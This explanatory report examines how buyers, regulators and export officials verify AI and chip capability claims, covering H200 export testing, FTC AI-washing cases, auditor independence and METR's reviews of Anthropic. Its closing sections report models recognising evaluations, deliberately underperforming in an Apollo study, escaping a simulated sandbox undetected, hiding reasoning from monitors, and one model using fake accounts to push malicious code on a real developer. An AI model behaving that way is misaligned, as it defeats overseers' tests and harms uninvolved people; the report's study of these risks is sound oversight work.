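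The exporter has to give BIS the laboratory's name and address, but no laboratory's name seems to have become public. Outsiders therefore can't judge the laboratories' competence or look for other business ties to Nvidia or AMD.

Testing in the United States may also have a financial purpose. These chips are made mainly in Taiwan, and shipments from there straight to China still face a presumption of denial, so the exporter has to bring the chips to America first. President Trump had demanded a 25% cut of the China sales, but the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. On 14 January he imposed a 25% import duty on a similar group of chips, according to the law firm Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Charging the duty when the chips arrive for testing avoids the ban on export taxes.

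### When advertising and transistor counts matter

For some less powerful chips, the way a maker advertises the product can affect whether it needs a licence. Since 2023 the control-list entry for AI chips has treated chips "designed or marketed" for data centres differently from other chips. For example, a chip with a TPP of 3,000 and an area of 400 square millimetres has enough performance in a small enough area to fall under the entry if the maker sells it for data centres. The entry doesn't cover the same chip if the maker designed and marketed it only for video games.

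An official can check the marketing on the company's website in an hour, and a page recommending racks of these chips for training chatbots would be strong evidence, but the maker can delete the page. Even if the maker advertises honestly, a Chinese company can put gaming chips in a server. The entry limits this risk by withholding this exemption from chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more.

Another rule, from January 2025, relies on the companies that package chips. A chip designer usually sends its plans to a foundry such as TSMC in Taiwan, which makes the bare pieces of silicon, called dies. A packaging company then mounts one or more dies in a finished chip. The foundry can be mistaken about where its dies will end up. In 2024 analysts opened a Huawei AI processor and found a die made by TSMC, which American rules barred from supplying Huawei. TSMC had apparently made the die for another Chinese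 customer.

The 2025 rule makes the foundry presume that an advanced die is meant for a controlled AI chip. An approved packaging company can overcome the presumption by attesting that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The packager estimates the number by multiplying each die's area by the number of transistors the manufacturing process fits into a square millimetre. A die of 250 square millimetres, at 100 million transistors per square millimetre, has about 25 billion. A package with two of these dies has about 50 billion, which exceeds the limit, but the foundry might never learn that the package contains two.

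The packager works for the chip designer, so it has a conflict of interest much like the laboratory's. But an inspector can open a single chip and measure it, so a packager that lies about the transistor count runs a real risk of being caught. The H200, with 80 billion transistors, would be hard to pass off as a chip with fewer than 30 billion.

### Many licences and few deliveries

The H200 licences produced few sales at first. On 24 February 2026 a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia hadn't sold any H200s to China (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). In March Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had licences for "many customers in China" and was restarting production (Bloomberg, *Nvidia CEO Says Company Firing Up H200 Production for China*, 2026).

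By May BIS had cleared H200 sales to more than ten Chinese companies, but the Chinese government had not formally approved the imports (MLex, *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). In August a limited number of the chips reached ByteDance and Tencent under Chinese import licences (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

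Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in one quarter. At roughly $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips. When the company reported this figure in November, it announced that it had stopped shipping the chips and left Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecast (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

On 19 November the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licence records. Exporters had asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). An analyst at the investment research firm Bernstein took the ratio of about one in four as a sign that BIS wasn't approving everything "willy nilly".

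The low approval rate is weak evidence of careful review, because another part of the rule would have forced BIS to refuse many requests anyway. Exports of a chip to China can't exceed half of what its maker has shipped to American customers. In January the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) calculated that this cap would let China buy almost 900,000 H200-equivalent chips. If that estimate was about right, BIS approved nearly as many chips as it could, and the rate was low mostly because exporters asked for so many.

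### Doubts about the customers

The published records raised doubts about the buyers, but there seem to be no reports that a laboratory passed a chip it should have failed. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD together received approval for 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total. All four are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, although some approved buyers were added to it only after getting their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The January rule excludes military users but doesn't mention that list.

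Nvidia's applications also named two little-known companies, Maginfra and New Matrix. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, called them "fake companies" and suspected they were "smuggling fronts". Reporters found empty offices, unknown addresses and ties to sanctioned military suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*. An empty office is a good reason to ask where the chips will go, though it doesn't prove smuggling, since a purchasing company may keep its servers elsewhere. Every application in the records had rated the risk of diversion to another user as "low".

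Officials may not have had time to ask. Three people told The Information that Kessler pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). Two of them said he had told staff to approve some exports over other departments' objections (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*).

These accounts are anonymous. A BIS spokesperson replied that several agencies take part in licensing decisions. This doesn't contradict the accounts, because BIS can consult a department and then overrule it. Nvidia said the process had taken more than half a year and the approvals came with strict conditions.

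### Verifying the chip and verifying the customer

The rule requires an outside party to test the chip but not to check the customer, even though the H200's specifications were already public and information about customers often wasn't. Laboratory testing can still catch an exporter that ships a more powerful chip labeled as an H200, but it can't show where a chip will go after export.

The exporter gets most of its evidence about the customer from the customer itself. The customer describes how it screens its own clients, how it guards the building that will house the chips, and who will use the chips remotely. The exporter passes this to BIS and confirms that no military user will get access. BIS promises to check the relevant parts "routinely", by whatever methods it considers appropriate, but the rule doesn't require anyone to visit the building before the chips are exported.

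A site visit could settle some questions quickly. An H200 can draw 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need seven megawatts before cooling, far more than an ordinary office can supply. An inspector could compare the number of chips on the licence with the building's electricity connection, then return six months later to count the chips. But American officials need the Chinese government's cooperation to inspect sites in China.

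Even a good inspection can miss a later transfer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls verification inside China "structurally very difficult", because buyers can redirect chips after import and use shell companies to hide who benefits. A customer can also keep every chip in place and rent out the computing power. BIS's November rule on remote access addresses a related problem, Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, said China had been exploiting such loopholes "for years" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026)).

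CNAS judged the January rule's safeguards, including the laboratory test, "almost entirely unenforceable." That seems right for the conditions on customers but too harsh for the test, which BIS can enforce by refusing to let a shipment leave without a certificate. If BIS doubts the first laboratory, it can send a few chips to a second.

### Why the method doesn't carry over to AI models

A model would be easier to test than a shipment of chips in one respect, because all copies of a model are identical. A laboratory could test one copy and use a cryptographic hash to confirm that the exported file matched it, but it would have difficulty deciding what to measure.

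Engineers can calculate a chip's maximum TPP from its computing units and clock speed. Nobody can calculate a similar maximum for a model, and a low test score may only mean that the tester used poor prompts or a weak harness. Chips have a milder version of this problem, because better software can get more useful work out of the same H200. But software can't raise the chip's theoretical peak, which is what the rule limits.

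Models are also easier than chips to change after export. A customer can't add computing units to an H200, but it can train an exported model further, and the certificate would then describe only the version that was exported.

When testing models, a government could keep the rest of the procedure, including an outside laboratory, a certificate before export and the power to disqualify a careless tester. Instead of choosing a sample of chips, the laboratory would choose the tasks and keep them secret from the developer. Its certificate could state that a named team spent, for example, 200 hours trying to get the model to break into a test network, what methods the team used and how far it got. The certificate couldn't honestly state that the model's hacking ability was below a fixed limit, so a licensing officer would have to judge whether a foreign military could do better with more time.

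## Legal penalties for false claims

Courts and regulators usually examine a capability claim only after someone has bought the product or invested in its maker. They can make the vendor stop repeating the claim or return money, and in the worst cases a court can send the vendor's executives to prison. These penalties give a vendor a reason to be careful about what it claims, even to buyers who can't test the product.

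### Evidence before the claim

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices most advertising in the United States. Under the FTC (1984) policy statement on substantiation, a company needs a "reasonable basis" for any objective claim before publishing it. A company that advertises a 90% hit rate for an untested drone is therefore breaking the law, even if later tests show a rate of 92%, though such tests may persuade the FTC to drop the case or issue a narrower order.

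A company whose advertisement mentions evidence, as in "tests prove", must have that evidence. Otherwise, the amount of evidence required depends on factors such as the harm a false claim would do, the cost of testing, and what experts in the field consider reasonable. These factors conflict for a drone, because soldiers may die if the claimed hit rate is false, which calls for many test flights, but every hit destroys a drone. The policy statement doesn't set a number of trials.

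The rule makes the FTC's job much easier. Proving that a hit rate is false could take dozens of test flights. To prove that the company had no reasonable basis for the claim, the FTC can ask for the company's test records and check whether they support it.

### Workado's 98% accuracy

The Arizona company Workado sold a tool that marks sentences as probably written by AI. Until June 2024, its website advertised 98% accuracy and said the tool was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. The FTC alleged in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* that Workado had neither built nor tested the tool's model. Students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online. They had trained it only on summaries of academic papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT.

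Workado took its figure from the students' results on academic text. The students' results on other text were also public and were much worse. At best, the model classified 74.5% of those texts correctly, and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written ones.

The head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau said the product "did no better than a coin toss", and the FTC gave its accuracy on general text as 53%, but that figure is the share of AI-written texts it detected. If both results came from the same test and half of its texts were AI-written, the model correctly identified nearly 96% of the human-written ones, whereas a coin toss would wrongly flag half of them. The advertised 98% was still far too high for the marketing copy that Workado's customers submitted.

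Workado settled in 2025 without admitting or denying the charges, and paid nothing. The order, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* (2025), forbids the company to advertise a detector's effectiveness unless qualified people have objectively gathered evidence for the claim, using methods their profession accepts. Workado must keep its test data, any results that contradict its claims, and records of how it kept training data out of the test and why the test suits the product's expected uses. The order lasts 20 years. A city buying a chatbot could copy many of these requirements into its contract.

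### DoNotPay's "robot lawyer"

DoNotPay, based in London, sold Americans a subscription to "the world's first robot lawyer", at one time for $36 every two months. It promised "ironclad" letters demanding payment and help with lawsuits. The FTC alleged in *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc* that the company had never hired a lawyer to check the service's work and that its staff had not tested most of the legal features. A customer who wanted to sue over an assault could describe it only in a short phrase, which the service turned into a half-page letter. The website also credited the Los Angeles Times with praise that came from a high-school student's opinion piece on the newspaper's site for young writers.

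DoNotPay's chief executive promised California's bar association in January 2022 to stop using the phrase "robot lawyer", but the FTC still found it in app stores in November 2023. According to the FTC, its final order of January 2025 required the company to pay $193,000, notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has sufficient evidence. DoNotPay said the case concerned services it had discontinued and a few hundred customers, according to Gizmodo's *DoNotPay Has to Pay Up Over ‘World’s First Robot Lawyer’*.

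A policy group asked for independent audits of DoNotPay's AI. The FTC (2025) replied that it would not require them because the duty to hold evidence was enough. The company therefore arranges its own tests, and an outsider examines them only if the FTC asks for the records.

### Cox Media Group's "Active Listening"

From 2023 to mid-2024, Cox Media Group sold small businesses a service called Active Listening, which supposedly used AI to pick up conversations through phones, televisions and smart speakers and identify nearby people who were about to buy. The FTC alleged in *In the Matter of CMG Media Corporation* that the service used no voice data. It alleged that Cox was instead reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup, and that only a fraction of the people on those lists lived near the business that paid for them.

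A roofing company could have tested the service by asking ten neighbours to talk about leaking roofs beside their phones for a week, then looking for their addresses on the next list. It could also have checked how many people on the list lived within driving distance.

Cox agreed to pay $880,000, and two smaller firms $25,000 each, in settlements that the FTC announced in May 2026. The FTC (2026) made the orders final in August. One of the smaller firms, MindSift, had supplied the service that Cox sold under the Cox name. The FTC charged both smaller firms with giving Cox the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive its customers by providing sales material and suggested answers to customers' questions. By the same reasoning, a company that supplies vision software to a drone maker could be liable for false sales material provided with the software.

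This was the FTC's thirteenth AI-washing case since 2024, according to DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026). Seven of the last eight concerned claims made to other businesses, so a company can't assume that the FTC protects only consumers. Some cases concern how much of the work the software does. Growth Cave had said its software would "automate nearly 100% of the process" of running an online course, according to DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving “AI-washing”* (2026). But users had to upload their own advertisements, set appointments and enter the messages to customers.

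### Why the FTC withdrew its Rytr order

In December 2025 the FTC set aside an order from a year earlier that had banned the software company Rytr from offering an AI service that wrote product reviews. In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the FTC concluded that the original complaint had not described a violation. The complaint didn't allege that anyone had published a false review written with the tool, or that Rytr knew its customers would use it to deceive. The tool also had honest uses, such as drafting a review for a customer to edit. The FTC decided that, without a violation, the order only burdened AI innovation, which the agency was supposed to avoid under a White House plan.

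The withdrawal doesn't relax the rule on capability claims. The complaint hadn't accused Rytr of overstating what its software could do, and the FTC cited DoNotPay as an example of the cases it would continue to bring. But the withdrawal means a 20-year order may last only as long as the FTC supports it. Frankfurt Kurnit's *No More Rytr's Block* reports more reopened FTC orders in 2025 than in any earlier year.

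### Puffery and factual claims

A seller needs no evidence for puffery, which the Association of National Advertisers describes in ANA (2024) as obvious hyperbole and other claims that nobody can measure. Compare two sentences about the drone:

- "The drone every commander dreams of."
- "Hits a vehicle on nine launches out of ten."

A claim is puffery if no test could prove it false, whereas a seller needs evidence for a factual claim. Context can turn puffery into a factual claim. "The smartest drone in the sky" is puffery on a poster, but above a chart of rival drones' hit rates it becomes a claim that this drone hits its targets more often than its rivals.

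Puffery also includes statements too exaggerated for anyone to believe, according to Kelley Drye's *Advertising and Marketing Standards*. AI has weakened this defense because it has made such claims more believable. Few people in 2010 would have believed that software could do a lawyer's work, but many customers in 2023 might have. The FTC treated "robot lawyer", together with DoNotPay's detailed promises, as a claim about performance. In the Cox case, the agency counted the product's name as part of the deception.

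A vendor's statement that its drone "finds and strikes vehicles autonomously" is a factual claim with several possible meanings. In Grossman's model, a sceptical buyer gives a vague claim its least favourable meaning. The FTC expects the seller to have evidence for any reasonable interpretation it should have foreseen. Many buyers would take this statement to mean that the drone chooses its own targets, so if a pilot chooses them, the vendor should say so.

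### Investors, competitors and the government as customer

Other laws let different people challenge the same brochure, but most of them require more proof than the FTC needs.

| Law | Who can bring a case | What they must prove |
|---|---|---|
| FTC Act | The FTC | The claim misled customers about something important to them, or the seller lacked evidence for it |
| Securities fraud | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), prosecutors or investors | The company misled investors about something important, usually knowingly or recklessly. Investors must also show that this caused their loss |
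| Lanham Act | A competitor | An advertisement was false or misleading, was likely to deceive many customers about something important, and harmed the competitor |
| False Claims Act | The Justice Department, or a whistleblower on the government's behalf | The seller knowingly or recklessly used a falsehood to get paid, and it mattered to the decision to pay |

Securities law protects investors, so the founder of the shopping app Nate faces charges over what he told them rather than what he told customers. *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026) reports that the SEC brought its first AI-washing cases in 2024, against investment advisers, and that shareholders have filed several class actions in 2026. What an executive knew is often the hardest part to prove, so internal records such as Nate's automation dashboard are important evidence.

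Under the Lanham Act, a competitor must prove that the claim is false or misleading, and usually can't win just by showing that the seller had no evidence. If the claim is literally false, such as "AI-powered" for a product with no AI, the court presumes that customers were deceived. For an ambiguous claim, the competitor typically needs a customer survey, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *False Advertising Liability, FTC Scrutiny, and Competitive Litigation* (2026). A court can stop the advertising before trial. Rival drone makers would be well placed to bring such cases because they have the ranges and jammers to test each other's products. The firm's lawyers write that competitors are increasingly willing to sue over AI washing, but they don't name a suit.

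Disappointed customers can't sue under the Lanham Act and have to rely on contracts or other consumer laws. Their claims can still be expensive for a large seller. In May 2026 Apple agreed to a proposed $250 million settlement with iPhone buyers who said it had advertised AI features that weren't ready. The settlement covers about 37 million devices, which works out to less than $7 per device, although buyers who file a claim could receive $25 to $95.

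The False Claims Act fits the sale of a drone to the US Army better than the other laws do. National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (2026) warns contractors against overstating a model's accuracy, implying they tested it in conditions they didn't, and charging for "AI development" that people did by hand. Sales language that would pass as puffery elsewhere is risky in a proposal to the government. The article calls the Justice Department's enforcement on AI "active and expanding", but cites no case whose outcome depended on what an AI product could do.

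The government can recover three times its loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. If the Army paid $5 million for drones worth $2 million, the vendor could owe $9 million before penalties. A whistleblower can receive up to 30% of the money recovered, which gives an engineer who saw the drones fail test flights a reason to come forward. But the case becomes much weaker if the Army knew about the failures and paid anyway, because that suggests the failures didn't matter to its decision. The Pentagon has bought weapons after poor test reports before, so a vendor could plausibly make this argument.

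### Whether the penalties deter

If a false claim brings a vendor an extra $1 million and the vendor has a one-in-ten chance of having to pay it back, the expected cost is $100,000, so lying is profitable. The payment would have to be ten times the gain to remove the profit. The FTC usually can't fine a company for its first deceptive claim and seeks refunds for customers instead. Once a company is under an order, the FTC can seek up to $53,088 for each violation, so a company that repeated a banned claim in 100 advertisements could owe $5.3 million. The triple damages under the False Claims Act deter lying better because they make it unprofitable once the chance of getting caught exceeds one in three.

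The FTC also has difficulty getting money from a company that refuses to settle. In a case like Cox's, according to DLA Piper, it would first have to win an order in its own administrative proceeding and then sue in federal court. In March 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court that covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled that the first step was unconstitutional for claims of deceptive advertising. Cooley's *Fifth Circuit Holds FTC Adjudication of Deceptive Advertising Claims Is Unconstitutional* (2026) describes consequences for the agency's ability to obtain money. The case concerned Intuit, a tax-software company based in California, so a seller can benefit even if its headquarters are outside those three states. The ruling doesn't obviously affect orders that companies have agreed to, according to PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight*, but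 it gives companies that haven't settled a reason to bargain harder.

Enforcement is also slow. The order against Workado came 14 months after it stopped making the 98% claim, and the order against Cox came about two years after it stopped selling Active Listening. In that time, a drone maker might replace its product several times. An order could still protect people who buy the later models, and buyers can look up a vendor's past orders before they sign.

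### Foreign buyers and secret test results

The FTC won refunds for American customers of DoNotPay, which is registered in Delaware but has its main office in London. A foreign defense ministry that buys an American drone gets less help from US law. The FTC could act against deceptive conduct in the United States, but it is unlikely to prioritize a foreign army's complaint. The False Claims Act generally protects only money that the US government pays or provides.

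The ministry would therefore depend mostly on its contract. An arbitration clause helps, because courts in most countries will enforce an award against the seller's assets. The ministry would still have to prove a breach, which is hard if the contract promises only that the drone "works under jamming".

Secrecy can block even a well-written claim. To show that a drone failed, the ministry might have to reveal which jamming signal defeated it, and an enemy could use that information. A closed hearing reduces the risk, but some governments will prefer to accept the loss.

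Secrecy can also prevent a court from deciding who was at fault. The US Navy cancelled a stealth aircraft, the A-12, in 1991 and blamed the contractors for falling behind. The contractors replied that the government had withheld what it knew about stealth technology. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that judges couldn't settle this dispute without exposing military secrets. As a result, neither side could collect the money it claimed, which was $1.35 billion for the government and $1.2 billion for the contractors.

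## What independent verification requires

Legal penalties come only after the sale, so a buyer who can't test a product needs an independent tester to do it before buying. But if the vendor chooses and pays the tester, the payment alone can distort the result.

### Who picks and pays the tester

The best evidence on independent verification comes from audits of factory pollution. The Indian state of Gujarat requires many polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measures emissions in three seasons of the year and reports to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions.

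About half the plants carried on as before. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) per plant. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees on average, less than a proper audit cost, so some auditors probably skipped measurements. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the pool paid the more accurate half of the auditors 50% more than the least accurate quarter.

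Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely put pollution below the legal limit, often only just below it. The new system cut these false readings by 80%, to about 6%. The plants then polluted less, and the dirtiest cut their emissions most. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the incentives changed their reports. Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, their separate effects are unknown.

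Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. The findings should carry over best to tests that give nearly the same number when a second team repeats them. Chip testing is a good candidate because the exporter chooses the laboratory, as Gujarat's plants chose their auditors. BIS could assign a laboratory at random, charge the exporter a fixed fee, and have a second laboratory repeat one test in five. If a laboratory signed ten false certificates, the second laboratory would have an 89% chance of checking at least one of them.

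A city could likewise have a second team re-mark a fifth of a chatbot's answers. Repeating a test of an AI agent is harder, because two honest teams can get different scores by using different harnesses. Random assignment also requires many testers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, but far fewer organisations can test the most advanced models. Truthful reports mattered in Gujarat because the regulator often punished plants when it had evidence of violations, whereas a truthful report on a drone changes little if the ministry has already decided to buy it.

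### Test material the vendor has never seen

NIST has tested face recognition software for more than two decades, and its method is close to ideal for a product that does one well-defined task. A test of software that searches a database of faces works like this:

1. The developer writes its program to fit a standard interface and sends NIST a copy that runs without any connection to the developer.
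2. NIST runs the program on its own computers, with photographs that it has not given to developers. They include police mugshots and pictures from visa applications and border crossings.
3. The program compares each new photograph with a database of up to millions of people and gives each possible match a similarity score.
4. NIST sets the program's threshold so that it returns a false match in, for example, three of every 1,000 searches for people who aren't in the database.
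5. With the threshold fixed, NIST searches for people who are in the database and counts how many the program misses.
6. NIST publishes the error rates and speed under the developer's name.

Holding the false-match rate constant stops a developer from reducing its misses by accepting more false matches. In 2018 the best program failed to find the right person in about 0.2% of searches of 26.6 million photographs, compared with 4% for the best program in 2014. By 2025 the leading programs missed the right person in about 0.1% of searches of a database of 12 million people, although they did much worse on poor images. NIST also reported in 2019 that many programs produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for some demographic groups as for others, a difference vendors seldom advertised.

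Developers pay nothing to take part in NIST's tests, and once NIST has the photographs, testing another program costs little. But a developer can submit a prototype that it doesn't sell, so a buyer still has to check that the delivered version matches the one NIST tested. Developers can also submit new versions every few months and learn a little about the hidden photographs from each score.

Agents are harder to test this way. A photograph shows one person, and the program finishes in seconds, but an agent may work for hours, and its task can have many acceptable results. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The tester therefore has to examine the model and harness together, which is expensive.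 Most leading developers also don't release their model weights, so the tester has to send its secret tasks to the developer's servers.

Testers can also run out of hard tasks. In June 2026, the non-profit METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, used 38 of its hardest software tasks to test Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not set an upper limit on the model's ability from these tasks (METR, 2026). An expert may need weeks to write one good task for an agent, whereas NIST can collect more photographs of strangers.

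For weapons, the method works only for some components. An army could run a drone's vision model on secret footage from its own exercises and publish the detection and false-alarm rates. Allied armies could pool their footage so that it covered snow, desert and towns. This would cheaply reject bad vision models, but the army would still have to fly the drone to test the whole system.

### How much the tester can see

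An outside tester can measure what a model does on chosen tasks, but needs internal records to judge whether the company's safeguards work or whether the company left bad results out of its report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show outsiders how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor can do | Whether it is possible now |
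|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess mainly one system, relying heavily on information from the company | Yes, the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public material, rely less on the company's statements, and assess the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still less on trust | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet |

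The scheme covers claims about safety and security, but a buyer could use the same scale for claims about performance. A vendor that advertises a product as "independently audited" would then need to state the level of the audit, just as a vendor that advertises "passed military testing" needs to state the kind of test. At the two levels that are possible now, an auditor can't rule out that the company deceived it. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test or audit AI companies, including METR and UL Solutions, so they know the work well and would also gain from more demand for it.

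Access to internal material can change a reviewer's view. In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes read the internal version for METR (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

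The reviewers' best guess was still that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their reason matters as much as their conclusion, because good safeguards might also keep the next model safe, while limited capability won't protect anyone once models become more capable.

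This was a light review based on a single document. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but the reviewers say it did neither and that they changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic had already announced deeper access for METR. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk staff can. Anthropic has compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks.

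With that access, METR reviewed another part of the same August report, on the risk from AI that automates research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

But deeper access can make a tester more dependent on the company. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic in print is evidence that the company doesn't control its conclusions, but Anthropic could still end the arrangement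 after a worse report. A bank examiner can stay when the bank objects, because the law provides the access.

### Models that recognise tests

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the standard emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust only during the test. Researchers found the problem by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. An advanced AI model may recognise a test even if nobody programmed it to.

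*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation measures what a model tends to do, such as whether it stays within its permissions when it could exceed them. If the model behaves better because it suspects a test, the result overstates how well it will behave once deployed.

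The 96% figure measures how often the model considered that it might be in a test, which it was. This doesn't show that the model hid any ability, and a person who knows they are sitting an exam usually tries harder. The risk of deliberate underperformance is greatest when a low score would benefit the model or serve its aims. In 2024, Apollo Research, another evaluation group, let Claude 3.5 Sonnet read a document which said that the developers would remove its arithmetic skill if it scored well in arithmetic. The model's score dropped from nearly perfect to about a third. Models can therefore underperform on purpose, but nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 did so.

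The more likely error for a buyer is that a model works more carefully in the acceptance test than it will afterwards, while for an export official it is that a model conceals a dangerous skill. Both errors serve the vendor's interests, so neither the buyer nor the official can expect the vendor to look hard for them.

Reading the model's written reasoning is one way to look for deliberate failure, but it is becoming less reliable. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing down any working, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Earlier models could do this only with problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some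 properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than they expected.

Refusals can make a model look less capable too. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox (a closed environment that limits what a model can reach), Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out. That figure excludes refusals, which made up 64% of all the model's test runs. If refusals were equally common in the weakest sandbox, a tester who counted them as failures would report about 16%. The 16% figure describes how the model tends to behave, while 45% is closer to what it can do for someone who gets past the refusals.

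Testers can check whether a low score reflects what a model can do. If they have access to the weights, they can train the model briefly on a few correct answers. If its score then rises by more than so little training could explain, the model probably had the skill already. A buyer without the weights can mix the test questions with real work. If the model does equally well on both, recognising tests probably has little effect on its performance on that task.

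### Keeping secrets without hiding failures

Companies have some good reasons to withhold test evidence. Details of a model's training would help competitors, and a description of how to defeat a safeguard would help criminals.

Secrecy can leave readers with a conclusion they can't check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying the cuts were meant to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, and describe in general terms the important evidence it couldn't discuss.

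Anthropic can't veto the findings of METR's embedded team and can redact only material in categories agreed beforehand. A tester should always have at least those rights. But according to EconoTimes, Anthropic decides what falls into each category, and it would be safer to have an outside referee decide. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary and giving the full report to the audited company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. An army could likewise publish a drone's hit rate and number of flights while keeping the jamming frequencies in a secret annex. It could also publish a cryptographic hash of the full report, so that an arbitrator who later received the report could confirm that nobody had changed it.

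### Finding enough qualified testers

Testers need the skill to notice what a vendor left out, and few people have it. In September 2026 METR published an assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, which it carried out under an unpaid agreement (METR, 2026). METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. Anthropic could also edit the summary before METR approved the final text. The assessment is a useful second opinion, but much of it checked Anthropic's own figures.

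Governments are short of testers, especially since the Pentagon cut its testing office. Cities could share the cost of one. If the roughly 600 members of the GovAI Coalition each paid $5,000 a year, they would have $3 million, enough to fund a small laboratory that tested popular products on questions members have received. The laboratory would have to disclose which cities' rules it had used.

One team can also apply the same method to several vendors. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues recommend accrediting auditors and imposing waiting periods on people who move between auditors and AI companies. Strict waiting periods would reduce conflicts of interest but shrink the small pool of experts, many of whom learned the work inside those companies.

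### Who pays when a test goes wrong

A test can harm people who have nothing to do with it. In 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 in a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with the usual safeguards off and access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). XenoSpectrum adds that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they recognised the test.

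AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered the design of its tests before resuming most of its work about two months after it reported the incident. A private laboratory might also have faced lawsuits, and two months without income could have forced it to close.

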